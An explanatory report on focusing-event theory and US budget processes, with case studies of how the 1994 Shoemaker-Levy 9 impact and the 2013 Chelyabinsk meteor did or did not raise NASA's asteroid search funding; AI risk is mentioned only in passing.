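# Disasters, near misses and government budgets: how asteroid, biodefense and pandemic programs got funded, and what that implies for AI safety

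## What is a focusing event, and how can one change a government budget?

Some disasters are so rare that most governments never face one, yet a single one could kill millions of people. An asteroid strike is the standard example. Others are a biological attack, a severe pandemic and, in the view of many researchers, a loss of control over advanced AI. A common claim is that governments pay for protection against such disasters only after a shock. If so, people who want more protection can do little beforehand except get their plans ready.

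Four events can help test this idea. In July 1994, astronomers watched the fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. In February 2013, an asteroid exploded in the air near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the blast injured more than a thousand people, many of them through broken glass. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news offices and senators, and five people died. COVID-19, which doctors first identified in China in December 2019, killed more than two million people in little more than a year. Commentators have credited each of these events with a rise in US government spending on protection. The timing alone is weak evidence that the events caused the increases, because budgets rise for many reasons and some of the money may already have been planned.

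### Problems, proposals and politics

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare, harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The term comes from John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, he used interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington to explain why only a few issues get serious consideration there.

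In Kingdon's account, three "streams" run through the political system more or less independently. The first is the problems competing for officials' attention. The second is the proposals that analysts, civil servants and academics develop and refine, often for years before any politician asks for them. The third is politics: elections, the balance between the parties, interest groups' demands, and what politicians take the national mood to be. Occasionally the three come together and a policy window opens, a short period in which a stalled proposal has a chance of adoption. Someone usually has to connect the streams, and Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes them as individuals who put a great deal of time, energy and resources into getting a change onto the agenda.

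Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that a remedy may have to exist before a disaster happens, because attention often shifts to another problem before officials can work out options from scratch. They write that many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone uses them. On this view, a disaster mainly helps people who already have a plan.

Focusing events belong to the stream of problems. Statistics and evaluations of existing programs can also reveal a problem, but Kingdon thought these often need a push from something more dramatic. He used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on (such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine) and even a policymaker's personal experiences.

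Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disaster policy, narrowed it. His definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote in full, has four parts:

- The event is sudden and relatively rare.
- People can reasonably call it harmful, or it reveals the possibility of greater harm in future.
- The actual or possible harm falls on a definable area or community.
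- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

A comet that hurt nobody on Earth qualifies because of the clause about future harm. COVID-19 fits less well because it spread for months and reached every country. DeLeo and colleagues treat it as an unusually long event of a different type. People debating AI use a related term, "warning shot", for an event short of catastrophe that alerts people to a larger danger.

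Birkland's full term is *potential* focusing event. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper that revises his earlier work, he says that nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects have had time to show. He has usually looked for effects in the two years after an event, but he admits that some fade sooner and others take much longer. Someone studying budgets can therefore end up arguing in a circle, by calling an event "focusing" because spending rose afterwards and then using the focusing event to explain the rise.

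### Attention first, money later

Both theories explain how issues get attention. Kingdon built his to explain what gets onto the agenda, and Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, lists this as one of its main limits, because many issues reach the agenda and go no further. Later researchers have tried to address this by splitting Kingdon's policy window in two. In one version, which Signé describes, problems and possible solutions first combine into a policy proposal, which must then survive a separate contest over votes, vetoes and party numbers before it becomes law.

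The evidence, too, is mostly about attention rather than budgets. DeLeo and colleagues studied infectious disease outbreaks between 1995 and 2020, counting related entries in the *Congressional Record* (the transcript of what members say in Congress) and stories in the *New York Times* each quarter. Excluding COVID-19, they found that an increase of about 39,500 cases, one standard deviation in their data, went with roughly 26% more entries in the *Record* and 48% more stories in the newspaper. Outbreaks do affect what legislators talk about, but the study did not measure spending, and a member of Congress can give a speech about Ebola without voting for money to fight it.

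Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what the solutions would cost, and then loses interest. The response may also vary from one disaster to the next. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study whose abstract appeared in May 2026, compared Google searches for eighteen hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Public interest was significantly lower in the two later groups. The sample is small, however, and searches measure the public's interest, which may differ from Congress's priorities.

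Public attention to an event can lead to funding partly because spending is one of the few things a legislature can do quickly. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else. Birkland and a colleague, Regina Lawrence, followed these explanations through the press and Congress and found that few of them ended up in law. Congress does not run schools and cannot easily restrict films or music, so it settled on harsher penalties and more funding for school security and violence prevention.

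DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters give more money to existing programs without examining whether those programs work. Even a large budget increase is therefore poor evidence that a government has learned anything from a disaster.

### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

Two American accidents that seem similar, ten years apart, drew very different political responses. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. According to the publisher's summary of *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997), public anger over the highly visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over legislation on spill cleanup. The resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills, according to DeLeo and colleagues.

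Birkland emphasizes how the spill looked. Television showed oiled birds and beaches in a place that Americans thought of as untouched wilderness, and he wonders whether the same accident would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, when pictures took longer to send. After the spill, environmental groups testified in Congress more often and named particular spills when they did. Oil company representatives testified less often, and when they did, they preferred to discuss oil spills in general.

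In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. There was no visible damage and, by all accounts, no one died. In this case the industry was willing to talk to Congress about the accident, because it could argue that the plant's several layers of protection had worked. Opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Nuclear power was already a polarized subject, and Birkland found that the accident had less concrete results than the oil spill did.

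The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, on whom Birkland relies for this part of the history, date the collapse of the American nuclear industry to before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe caused it. For years a closed circle of the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress had run nuclear policy and promoted the technology. By 1974 that circle had broken up, and Baumgartner and Jones consider civilian nuclear power to have been "for all practical purposes, dead" five years before the accident. Plans for new reactors did shrink, and the decline was plain by the early 1980s, but somebody who compared only 1978 with 1982 would blame the accident for a decline that had begun without it.

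Two cases are too few to show that polarization decides the outcome, especially since the accidents also differed in visible harm and a bill was waiting in one case. Still, the comparison is consistent with *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), which looked at natural disasters and industrial accidents more broadly. Most such events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, but what happened next varied with the type of event and how the interested groups had organized.

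### How the US government decides what to spend

How an event could change a budget depends on how American agencies get their money. No single law sets the annual federal budget, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*. This causes much confusion about how large a program is.

The US government budgets by fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. FY2032, for example, will begin on 1 October 2031. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, would normally send agencies its instructions for FY2032 in the spring of 2030. Agencies would normally return their plans in September 2030, about thirteen months before the fiscal year begins. Over the following months the White House reviews the plans, cuts some items, raises others, and decides what the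 President will request. The White House's central role comes from statutes, above all the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921; the Constitution gives the President no explicit part in budgeting, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2022) explains.

The result is the President's budget request, which is due in Congress by the first Monday in February. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a set of recommendations that Congress may consider but need not adopt, though news reports often treat it as the budget itself.

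Congress then considers two kinds of law. An authorization creates a program or permits spending on it, but provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, and under the Constitution no money can leave the Treasury without one (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*, 2020). A program can therefore have a legal mandate, a director and an authorized spending level of hundreds of millions of dollars, and still receive almost nothing. Its base budget is what it gets through the regular yearly appropriations. If Congress has not finished those bills by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding.

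Congress can also add money outside this routine, through a supplemental appropriation during the fiscal year. Supplemental appropriations typically cover urgent and unanticipated needs such as natural disasters or military operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process*. In a rescission, Congress cancels funds it has already appropriated, for instance because an agency has not yet spent them.

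These dates delay the regular budget's response to a disaster. Suppose a disaster happens in mid-February 2030. The regular appropriations for FY2030 are normally settled by then, and the President's request for FY2031 has just gone to Congress. The first budget that agencies can plan from the beginning with the disaster in mind is the one for FY2032, which starts more than nineteen months after the event. Congress can act sooner by adding money to the FY2031 bills while it is still working on them, or by passing a supplemental within weeks. So the quickest money tends to be one-time money, and agencies often have to compete for a larger base budget when the alarm that Downs described has already begun to fade.

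### An invented program

A hypothetical federal office monitors a rare hazard on a base budget of $10 million a year. The hazard strikes in February 2030. In April, Congress passes a supplemental appropriation with $500 million for the office. In July, it passes an authorization that permits spending of $100 million a year from FY2031 to FY2035. In the regular appropriations bills, however, the appropriations committees have other priorities and provide $12 million. Two years after the disaster, the office still has some of its emergency money unspent, and Congress takes back $80 million.

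| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ million) | Base budget ($ million) | Supplemental ($ million) | Rescission ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2029 | no set level | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 (disaster in February) | no set level | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| 2031 | 100 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2032 | 100 | 12 | 0 | −80 |
| 2033 | 100 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2034 | 100 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 100 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A senator could add the supplemental to five years of authorized spending and announce a billion-dollar response. A newspaper could correctly report that the office's funding grew to 51 times its former level in FY2030. But the base budget rose by 20%, and inflation of 3% a year would offset most of that. At that rate, $12 million in FY2035 buys what about $10.4 million bought in FY2030, so the lasting increase is less than 4% after inflation.

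The one-time money may still have done a lot of good. If the office used it to buy a telescope or build a laboratory, that could serve for decades. But stockpiled drugs and vaccines expire, and staff hired on emergency funds will leave when the funds run out unless the base budget can pay them. So it makes sense to look at what a supplemental bought as well as its size, and to count it separately from the base budget when judging whether a government has changed its priorities.

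### Four tests

Four tests catch most errors in claims that an event changed a budget. They check when the budget changed, whether the change was already planned, whether something else could explain it, and whether it lasted.

An event can only have caused a budget decision that came after it. The relevant date is when somebody made the decision, which may be a White House choice in December or a vote in Congress in July, rather than the fiscal year in which the money appears. Agencies write their plans more than a year ahead, so a budget can rise in the year after a disaster because of a decision made before it. A similar test rules out the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as the cause of nuclear power's decline, which was under way by 1974.

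Even if the decision came after the event, someone may have designed the program, or asked for the money, before it. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Similarly, most of the aviation security measures that Congress took up after the attacks had long been familiar to specialists. An event can still matter when a plan already exists. The oil spill bill had gone so long without passing before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground that there is a strong case that the spill made the difference. Birkland now holds that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves. When a plan already existed, it is therefore better to say that the disaster accelerated or enlarged the program than that it created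 it, and much of the credit belongs to the people who had worked on it beforehand.

Rival causes are harder to deal with, because several often occur close together. The anthrax letters followed the September 11 attacks by a matter of weeks, and Birkland notes that their closeness in time made both more unsettling. Any rise in spending in 2002 therefore has at least two possible explanations. An election, a change of party control, a new report, a determined committee chair or an earlier disaster can also push spending in the same direction. DeLeo and colleagues cite 2017 research by O'Donovan, which suggests that policy windows tend to open after experience accumulates over several events, rather than after a single one. Researchers can check what officials said when they asked for the money, and whether comparable programs that the event did not affect grew at the same time, but this seldom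 gives a clear answer. An event may have been necessary for an increase but not sufficient, and the record may not show how much each cause contributed.

The test of persistence is the size of the base budget five or more years later, adjusted for inflation. In five years a program goes through several rounds of regular appropriations and at least one presidential election, and most of the people who voted for the emergency money have had to defend the program against other uses of the same funds. The invented office above would fail this test, though it would pass on timing and perhaps on prior plans and rival causes. Conversely, a program could get no emergency money and still have its base budget rise a little every year, with hardly anyone outside the field noticing.

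## Did the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 create the asteroid search program?

In early 1993 the astronomers Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered Shoemaker-Levy 9, a comet orbiting Jupiter. It had broken into pieces, which hit the planet in July 1994. The impacts released energy equal to millions of megatons of TNT and left dark clouds about as large as the Earth, according to NASA's 1995 *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*. Anyone with a small backyard telescope could see the clouds. Others followed the collision on the World Wide Web, then a novelty, which carried pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope and the South Pole.

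The collision harmed nobody and did little to change scientists' estimates of the danger to Earth. Large objects hit Jupiter at least a thousand times as often as they hit Earth, and the estimates for Earth were already solid by 1990. But people had never before watched such a large impact on a planet. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1998) argues that the comet led the public to see an impact as a real possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity. Chapman, a planetary scientist, took part in much of what he describes. He favored a larger search, though he had no funding to work on the subject himself.

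### A plan that came before the comet

In 1981 NASA held its first meeting of scientists on the danger of impacts. Gene Shoemaker chaired it but never finished the report. Chapman, who later interviewed several of the people involved, blames Shoemaker's habit of taking on too much work rather than any reluctance at NASA.

Congress became involved after a smaller scare in 1989, when an asteroid passed fairly close to the Earth and an exaggerated NASA press release led to headlines around the world. The professional society of American aerospace engineers recommended a faster search for asteroids and took the idea to the House science committee, according to NASA's *Introduction* to the study that followed. George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the committee for many years, was already interested. In September 1990 the committee directed NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding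 asteroids and one on deflecting them.

The first workshop's report, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, is dated January 1992, more than a year before astronomers discovered the comet. The group, led by the astronomer David Morrison, concentrated on asteroids more than 1 km across, because an impact that large could damage the climate and harvests worldwide. It believed that about two thousand of them crossed the Earth's orbit and that astronomers had found fewer than 10%. It thought six new telescopes could find about 90% in 25 years. Several countries would share the costs, which the group put at $50 million for construction and, in different passages, $8–10 million or $10–15 million a year for operation. It suggested $3 million in new money for NASA in FY1993, rising to $8 million by FY1997.

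NASA did little with the proposal. Many participants in the second workshop, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, came with ideas for using missile-defense technology against asteroids, and journalists suspected that Cold War weapons scientists were looking for new work. Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's solar system exploration, thought the search competed with the basic research he preferred. In 1992 NASA offered a reported $1.5 million to improve existing searches, but by the time it allocated the money in 1993, less than $500,000 remained.

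Brown kept trying. At a hearing in March 1993, he conceded that "none of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid," but argued that Congress should act anyway. In Kingdon's terms, the search had a finished proposal and a policy entrepreneur, but few people outside the field recognized the problem. A poll in early 1993 found that only 25% of the public had heard of it.

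### What Congress asked for in July 1994

According to Chapman, Congress asked NASA for a new committee before the comet's last fragments had hit Jupiter. The House science committee also approved an amendment to a NASA authorization bill. The amendment, reprinted in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison 1999), told NASA to identify and catalog within ten years, "to the extent practicable," all comets and asteroids more than 1 km across whose orbits cross the Earth's.

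The committee, which had asked for a study in 1990, now wanted the search itself, with a deadline and a minimum size for the objects to be found. The scientists who responded to the request attributed it partly to public interest in the comet. But the provision authorized the search without appropriating money for it, and it was only in the House's version of the bill. The committee also asked NASA for a program plan, although Morrison's group had delivered one two years earlier.

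Gene Shoemaker chaired NASA's new working group. Research sponsored by the Air Force had produced much better electronic light detectors, so fewer and smaller telescopes would now be enough. In June 1995 the group proposed two dedicated telescopes, one of them already under construction, with help from one or two existing ones. It estimated that this would cost NASA $24 million over five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. The search would find 60–70% of the large objects in ten years and more than 90% in fifteen, or 90% in ten with enough help from the Air Force and other countries. NASA was then spending about $1 million a year on searches. The group calculated that at that rate astronomers would find only about a quarter of the objects in ten years and would not reach 90% until the middle of the 21st century.

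### Why the goal took four years

The report came too late to benefit from the excitement over the collision. Shoemaker was again overcommitted in the months that followed, and his group took nearly a year to finish. The group had hoped for FY1996 funding, but the President sent his budget request for that year to Congress in February 1995, four months before the report was ready. In August, NASA passed the report to Congress but recommended against starting the survey because money was tight.

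By then Brown no longer chaired the committee, because Republicans had won the House in November 1994. Terry Dawson, the aide who had drafted much of Brown's work on asteroids, had also left. Chapman sees no notable difference between the parties on asteroids and gives more weight to the loss of particular people. Congress held no hearing on the Shoemaker report.

The search also had little support inside NASA. Its money came mainly from a planetary astronomy grants program of about $10 million a year, and other astronomers competing for those grants felt that looking for dangerous asteroids was not basic research. Spacewatch, one of the main search projects, received only a quarter of its funding from NASA and most of the rest from private donors. The Shoemakers reported that NASA gave them nothing in the year they discovered their comet.

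A search plan was already available, which is the condition Cairney and Zahariadis stress, but the policy window still closed without any funding. The committee had used its best opportunity to ask for a second plan, and when that plan arrived, nobody who could fund it was pushing for it.

### The 1998 goal and its rival causes

In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) larger than 1 km within ten years. Accounts differ on who set the goal. NASA Administrator Bolden said in his 2013 *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing* that Congress had given NASA the task in 1998. Chapman, writing in 1998, described the goal as one NASA had already put into its own strategic plan for space science.

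He traces the change to a period when NASA was rethinking its purposes. The bright comets Hyakutake and Hale-Bopp appeared in 1996 and 1997, and the discovery of possible fossil life in a Martian meteorite had encouraged the agency to organize its exploration around the theme "Origins." At a meeting in Colorado in May 1997, managers and advisers added the theme "Destiny," in which asteroid and comet impacts ranked high. The influence of Shoemaker-Levy 9 shows indirectly in the size limit and the ten-year deadline, which are the same as in the House committee's instruction of July 1994.

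The asteroid alarm came later, so it cannot explain a goal that NASA had already adopted. On 11 March 1998 newspapers around the world reported that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, might hit the Earth in 2028. Astronomers withdrew the warning the next day. Chapman told Congress in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998) that data published more than two months earlier were enough to rule out a collision, but that the few astronomers with any funding for such work had not had time to examine them. The alarm also doesn't explain why Carl Pilcher, the acting head of solar system exploration, wanted to do more about asteroids. He appointed a panel early in 1998 to review the search, and its meeting on 17 March happened to fall a few days after the headlines.

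The alarm did revive interest in Congress, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on 21 May. *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet on course for the Earth, was already in theaters, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, would follow that summer, as The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* noted that day. The films made it harder for officials to dismiss the subject, but they had some connection to the 1994 comet, because the makers of *Deep Impact* had hired the Shoemakers to help with the science.

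According to a NASA summary of the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998), Pilcher told the subcommittee that the agency had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year and would continue to spend at least that much. The hearing did not cause the increase, because NASA had already decided on it, though the agency may have wanted good news to bring to the subcommittee. Pilcher gave no date for the decision, so the March alarm could have influenced the amount.

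Technical progress probably mattered more than the films. By mid-1998 more than half of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects came from a single project, which used one of the new detectors on a telescope in New Mexico with Defense Department support. Pilcher said that upgrading existing telescopes would be enough, without the new one that Shoemaker's group had wanted, so NASA could take on the goal for very little money.

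The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that NASA could find $50 million for the Vice President's project to broadcast pictures of the Earth but not a few million dollars for asteroids. Another member, Ralph Hall, asked whether there had to be a calamity before anyone took the matter seriously. Gregory Canavan, a physicist from Los Alamos, thought the funding was still a third to a half too low. Chapman followed up with *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, where he asked Congress to give the search its own line in NASA's budget so that it would not take money from existing research. In July, four years after the committee's instruction, NASA announced a program office for near-Earth objects. In October, Chapman still knew of no concrete increase in funding.

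### A larger task on the same budget

The cheap search went better than its critics expected. By 2009 NASA was close to finding 90% of the objects larger than 1 km, a target it had been due to reach by 2008, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). In 2013 Bolden put the figure at 95% and said that none of the known large objects would threaten the Earth in the foreseeable future. NASA had spent about $4 million a year on the search in the early 2000s, according to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*, close to the running cost that Shoemaker's group had estimated.

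Astronomers then wanted to look for smaller objects, which could not threaten civilization but could destroy a city. SpaceNews reported that members at a House hearing in October 2002 heard that NASA did not think it should have a role in a follow-on search unless the work had to be done from space. Congress still ordered NASA, in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 meters or more across by 2020, but it provided no money for the search.

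Space.com's *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says* reports that NASA estimated the work would need $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years, which works out to at least $53 million a year. But for five years after the Act, the agency spent less than $4 million a year on the search, according to Casey Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). NASA's headquarters spent more on employee travel, notes Dreier, who follows space policy for the Planetary Society, an advocacy group that supports a larger search.

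| Period | Proposed spending | NASA's spending on the search |
|---|---|---|
| FY1993 | $3 million in new money (Spaceguard report) | less than $0.5 million in new money |
| 1995 | $4.3 million in the first year (Shoemaker report) | about $1 million |
| 1998, before the increase | $4.7 million in the third year (Shoemaker report) | $1.4–1.8 million |
| 1998, after the increase | $4.7 million in the third year (Shoemaker report) | $3 million, as announced |
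| Early 2000s | about $3.5 million a year (Shoemaker report) | about $4 million |
| FY2008 | at least $53 million a year (NASA's estimate for the 2005 Act) | $3.3 million |
| FY2009 | at least $53 million a year (NASA's estimate for the 2005 Act) | $3.7 million |

The National Research Council concluded that $10 million a year would never be enough to complete the 2005 survey, and that about $50 million a year for several years would probably complete it, but only by 2030. In an interim report in August 2009, which eWeek quoted, the council said that neither Congress nor the administration had sought new appropriations for the search, and that NASA was taking the money from other programs. Eleven years earlier, Chapman had asked Congress to prevent money from being diverted this way. Larger sums began to arrive only after 2010.

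### How much of this was the comet's doing?

The timing is consistent with the comet having prompted the July 1994 instruction, which the House committee approved in the same month as the impacts. The case that the comet increased funding is much weaker. The first clear increase came almost four years later, well outside the two years in which Birkland usually looks for effects, and NASA was still advising Congress not to start the survey a year after the collision.

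The search proposal already existed, and Brown was already championing it in Congress, before the Shoemakers and Levy found their comet. He would very likely have kept asking for a search without it. The comet probably made a committee willing to set a deadline, so it seems to have strengthened an existing campaign rather than created the program.

It is hard to credit the comet with the extra $1.5 million or so that Pilcher announced in 1998, because better detectors, NASA's new strategic plan, Pilcher's own interest and perhaps the March alarm were all more directly connected to the decision. The comet may still have contributed indirectly. The committee's instruction led to the Shoemaker report, and in 1998 Rohrabacher used that report's figures to criticize NASA for spending too little. He would have had a weaker case without a specific plan and price.

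The 1998 increase lasted but did not grow after inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third between 1998 and 2009, so the $3.7 million that NASA spent in FY2009 bought slightly less than $3 million had in 1998. Spending was still about two and a half times the 1995 level after inflation, enough to find most of the largest asteroids. Public attention and two instructions from Congress had added less than $3 million a year to the search over fifteen years.

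## Did the Chelyabinsk meteor raise NASA's planetary defense budget?

On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 18 meters across exploded roughly 23 km above Chelyabinsk, a Russian city of more than a million people. The blast damaged buildings and injured more than a thousand people. It had the force of 30 atomic bombs, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General. A comparison in SpaceNews (2019) implies an energy of about 440 kilotons of TNT.

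Nobody saw the asteroid coming, because it approached from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes cannot search. That same day, astronomers were expecting a different asteroid, 2012 DA14, which they had discovered a year earlier. It passed Earth safely some hours after the explosion. Asteroids were therefore already in the news when the first Russian dashcam videos appeared.

The meteor fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than the 1994 comet, because it hurt people in a particular city. Spending on planetary defense (finding near-Earth objects and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage) rose afterwards, from $20.5 million in FY2013 to $157 million in FY2019. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, a 2022 article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.com, acknowledges that funding had started to grow before the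 explosion, but says the explosion "galvanized interest in the threat." Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society doubts that the meteor was directly responsible for the increase.

### Spending before and after the meteor

The figures through FY2019 in the table below are Dreier's. Through FY2015, all of the money paid for observations, mostly with telescopes on the ground. Two spacecraft then became the main expense. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, crashed into a small asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit. NEO Surveyor is an infrared space telescope that will search for near-Earth objects after its planned launch in 2028.

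The later totals for FY2024 and FY2026 come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Amounts marked "at least" cover only NEO Surveyor, and those for FY2026 and FY2027 come from Kiraly's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (2026).

| Fiscal year | President's request ($ million) | Spent or enacted ($ million) | Spacecraft in development ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---|
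| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | none |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | none |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | none |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | none |
| 2013 (meteor in February) | 20.5 | 20.5 | none |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | none |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | none |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | DART, 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | DART, 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | DART, 41.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | DART, 98.0 |
| 2023 | at least 39.9 | 137.8 | NEO Surveyor |
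| 2024 | at least 209.7 | 296.7 | NEO Surveyor, 255.7 |
| 2026 | 304.2 | at least 300.0 | NEO Surveyor, 300.0 |
| 2027 | at least 283.7 | undecided; House committee bill has at least 283.7 | NEO Surveyor |

FY2020 to FY2022 are missing because Dreier, writing in 2019, had only proposals and projections for those years. FY2025 is missing because the White House's FY2027 request for NASA left out what the agency had spent in the last completed year. The Planetary Society criticizes this break with past practice in *Missing funding data*.

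Before the meteor, NASA's planetary defense spending had already grown more than fivefold in three years. It doubled in the first fiscal year after the meteor, then stayed almost flat for a year. The next big jump came in FY2019, six years after the meteor.

### When did the White House decide on the FY2014 increase?

Dreier argues that the Chelyabinsk meteor did not cause the FY2014 doubling, the increase easiest to credit to it, because the White House had already finalized its request for $40 million when the meteor exploded.

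The dates make this slightly less certain. In 2013 the White House missed the February deadline and published its budget request on 10 April, eight weeks after the meteor. Officials could have made a late addition, and Dreier cites no document showing when they settled the figure.

Still, the increase fits a plan that existed before the meteor. The FY2014 request included the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. A group working with the Keck Institute for Space Studies had published a study of this idea in April 2012. NASA needed to find a suitable asteroid first, and it told Congress that an expanded search would "support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid."

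Congress also had to agree, and it could have provided less than the White House wanted. In FY2011, when the government ran on continuing resolutions all year, NASA asked for $20.8 million and spent only $7.8 million. Congress passed the FY2014 appropriations in January 2014, eleven months after the meteor, and NASA received the full $40.5 million it had requested. The meteor may have made that easier, but NASA had also received its full request in FY2012, before the meteor.

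The FY2015 request is a better test because it was the first that NASA could prepare entirely after Chelyabinsk. The White House asked for $40 million, half a million less than the year before. It asked for $50 million in FY2016, but if the meteor had changed the administration's priorities, one would expect a larger and earlier increase. Congress could have moved faster by passing a supplemental appropriation for the search, but did not.

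The House science committee held a hearing on asteroids on 19 March 2013, and a Senate subcommittee held another the next day. A House member asked what NASA could do if a large asteroid were due to hit in three weeks. Charles Bolden, then NASA's administrator, replied that people should pray, and he blamed the lack of options on decades of putting the problem off. In 2014 the House's NASA authorization bill repeated the 2005 survey goal and called for a budget that would allow NASA to meet it on time, but, as in 1994, the authorization provided no money.

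### Why the search began to grow in 2010

The meteor did not cause the first large increase. In February 2010, three years before the meteor, the White House asked for $20.8 million for FY2011, more than five times its previous request.

*Defending Planet Earth*, a National Research Council report published early that year, partly explains the increase. It described what NASA could achieve at different levels of funding. The most expensive option, at about $250 million a year, included a space mission to test a way of deflecting an asteroid, so NASA had expert advice in favor of something like DART three years before Chelyabinsk. Dreier considers the report an important foundation for the increase but doubts that it was enough on its own, because the arguments for a larger search had been much the same when Congress ordered one in 2005.

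He thinks the budget grew because of plans to send astronauts to asteroids. In 2009 a committee appointed by the Obama administration found that Constellation, NASA's program to return people to the Moon, was unsustainable. It suggested more flexible plans in which astronauts might visit a near-Earth asteroid on the way to more distant goals. A few months later the FY2011 request canceled Constellation and proposed the larger search, in part to find asteroids that might serve as "destinations and resources" for exploration. Later in 2010, the administration's space policy directed NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

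The order of events supports Dreier, and so does NASA's explanation of what it wanted the money for. But agencies have a reason to tie their requests to the President's current goals. People at NASA who cared mainly about protecting the Earth would also have mentioned astronauts if that helped them get a better asteroid search.

The astronaut plans do not seem to have been the only reason for the funding. After the White House moved to cancel the Asteroid Redirect Mission in 2017, spending on observations dropped from $43.9 million in FY2017 to $35 million in FY2018, but rose to $59 million the next year. SpaceNews noted in 2019 that the search had kept its funding after the mission ended. The astronaut plans therefore explain when the money arrived better than they explain why NASA kept it.

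### DART and the laboratory that built it

Most of the growth in NASA's planetary defense budget after FY2014 came from DART. The mission cost $98 million in FY2019, or 84% of the budget's increase since FY2014.

Congress gave planetary defense $10 million more than the President requested in FY2017 and $26 million more in FY2018. It also funded DART before NASA formally proposed the mission in its FY2019 request. Dreier suspects that Congress wanted to give engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland their next project. The laboratory managed DART, and in 2017 it was finishing work on the Parker Solar Probe and had no other planetary missions in preparation.

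This part of Dreier's case is circumstantial. A legislator who wants to support a laboratory may also believe that the country should know how to deflect an asteroid, and Chelyabinsk may have made that belief more common. But the gap in the laboratory's schedule explains why Congress's interest appeared in the budget four years after the meteor, and the meteor itself does not. Dreier's employer campaigns for a larger program, so he has no obvious reason to play down an event its members could cite in appeals to Congress.

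### Did the meteor help in less direct ways?

Dreier concedes that Chelyabinsk "certainly didn't hurt" the effort to increase the budget. The meteor may have protected money that NASA had already won. Across-the-board cuts to federal spending took effect on 1 March 2013, two weeks after the explosion, but the asteroid search still received the full $20.5 million requested for FY2013. That was a small sum, though, and there is no direct evidence that anyone spared it because of the meteor.

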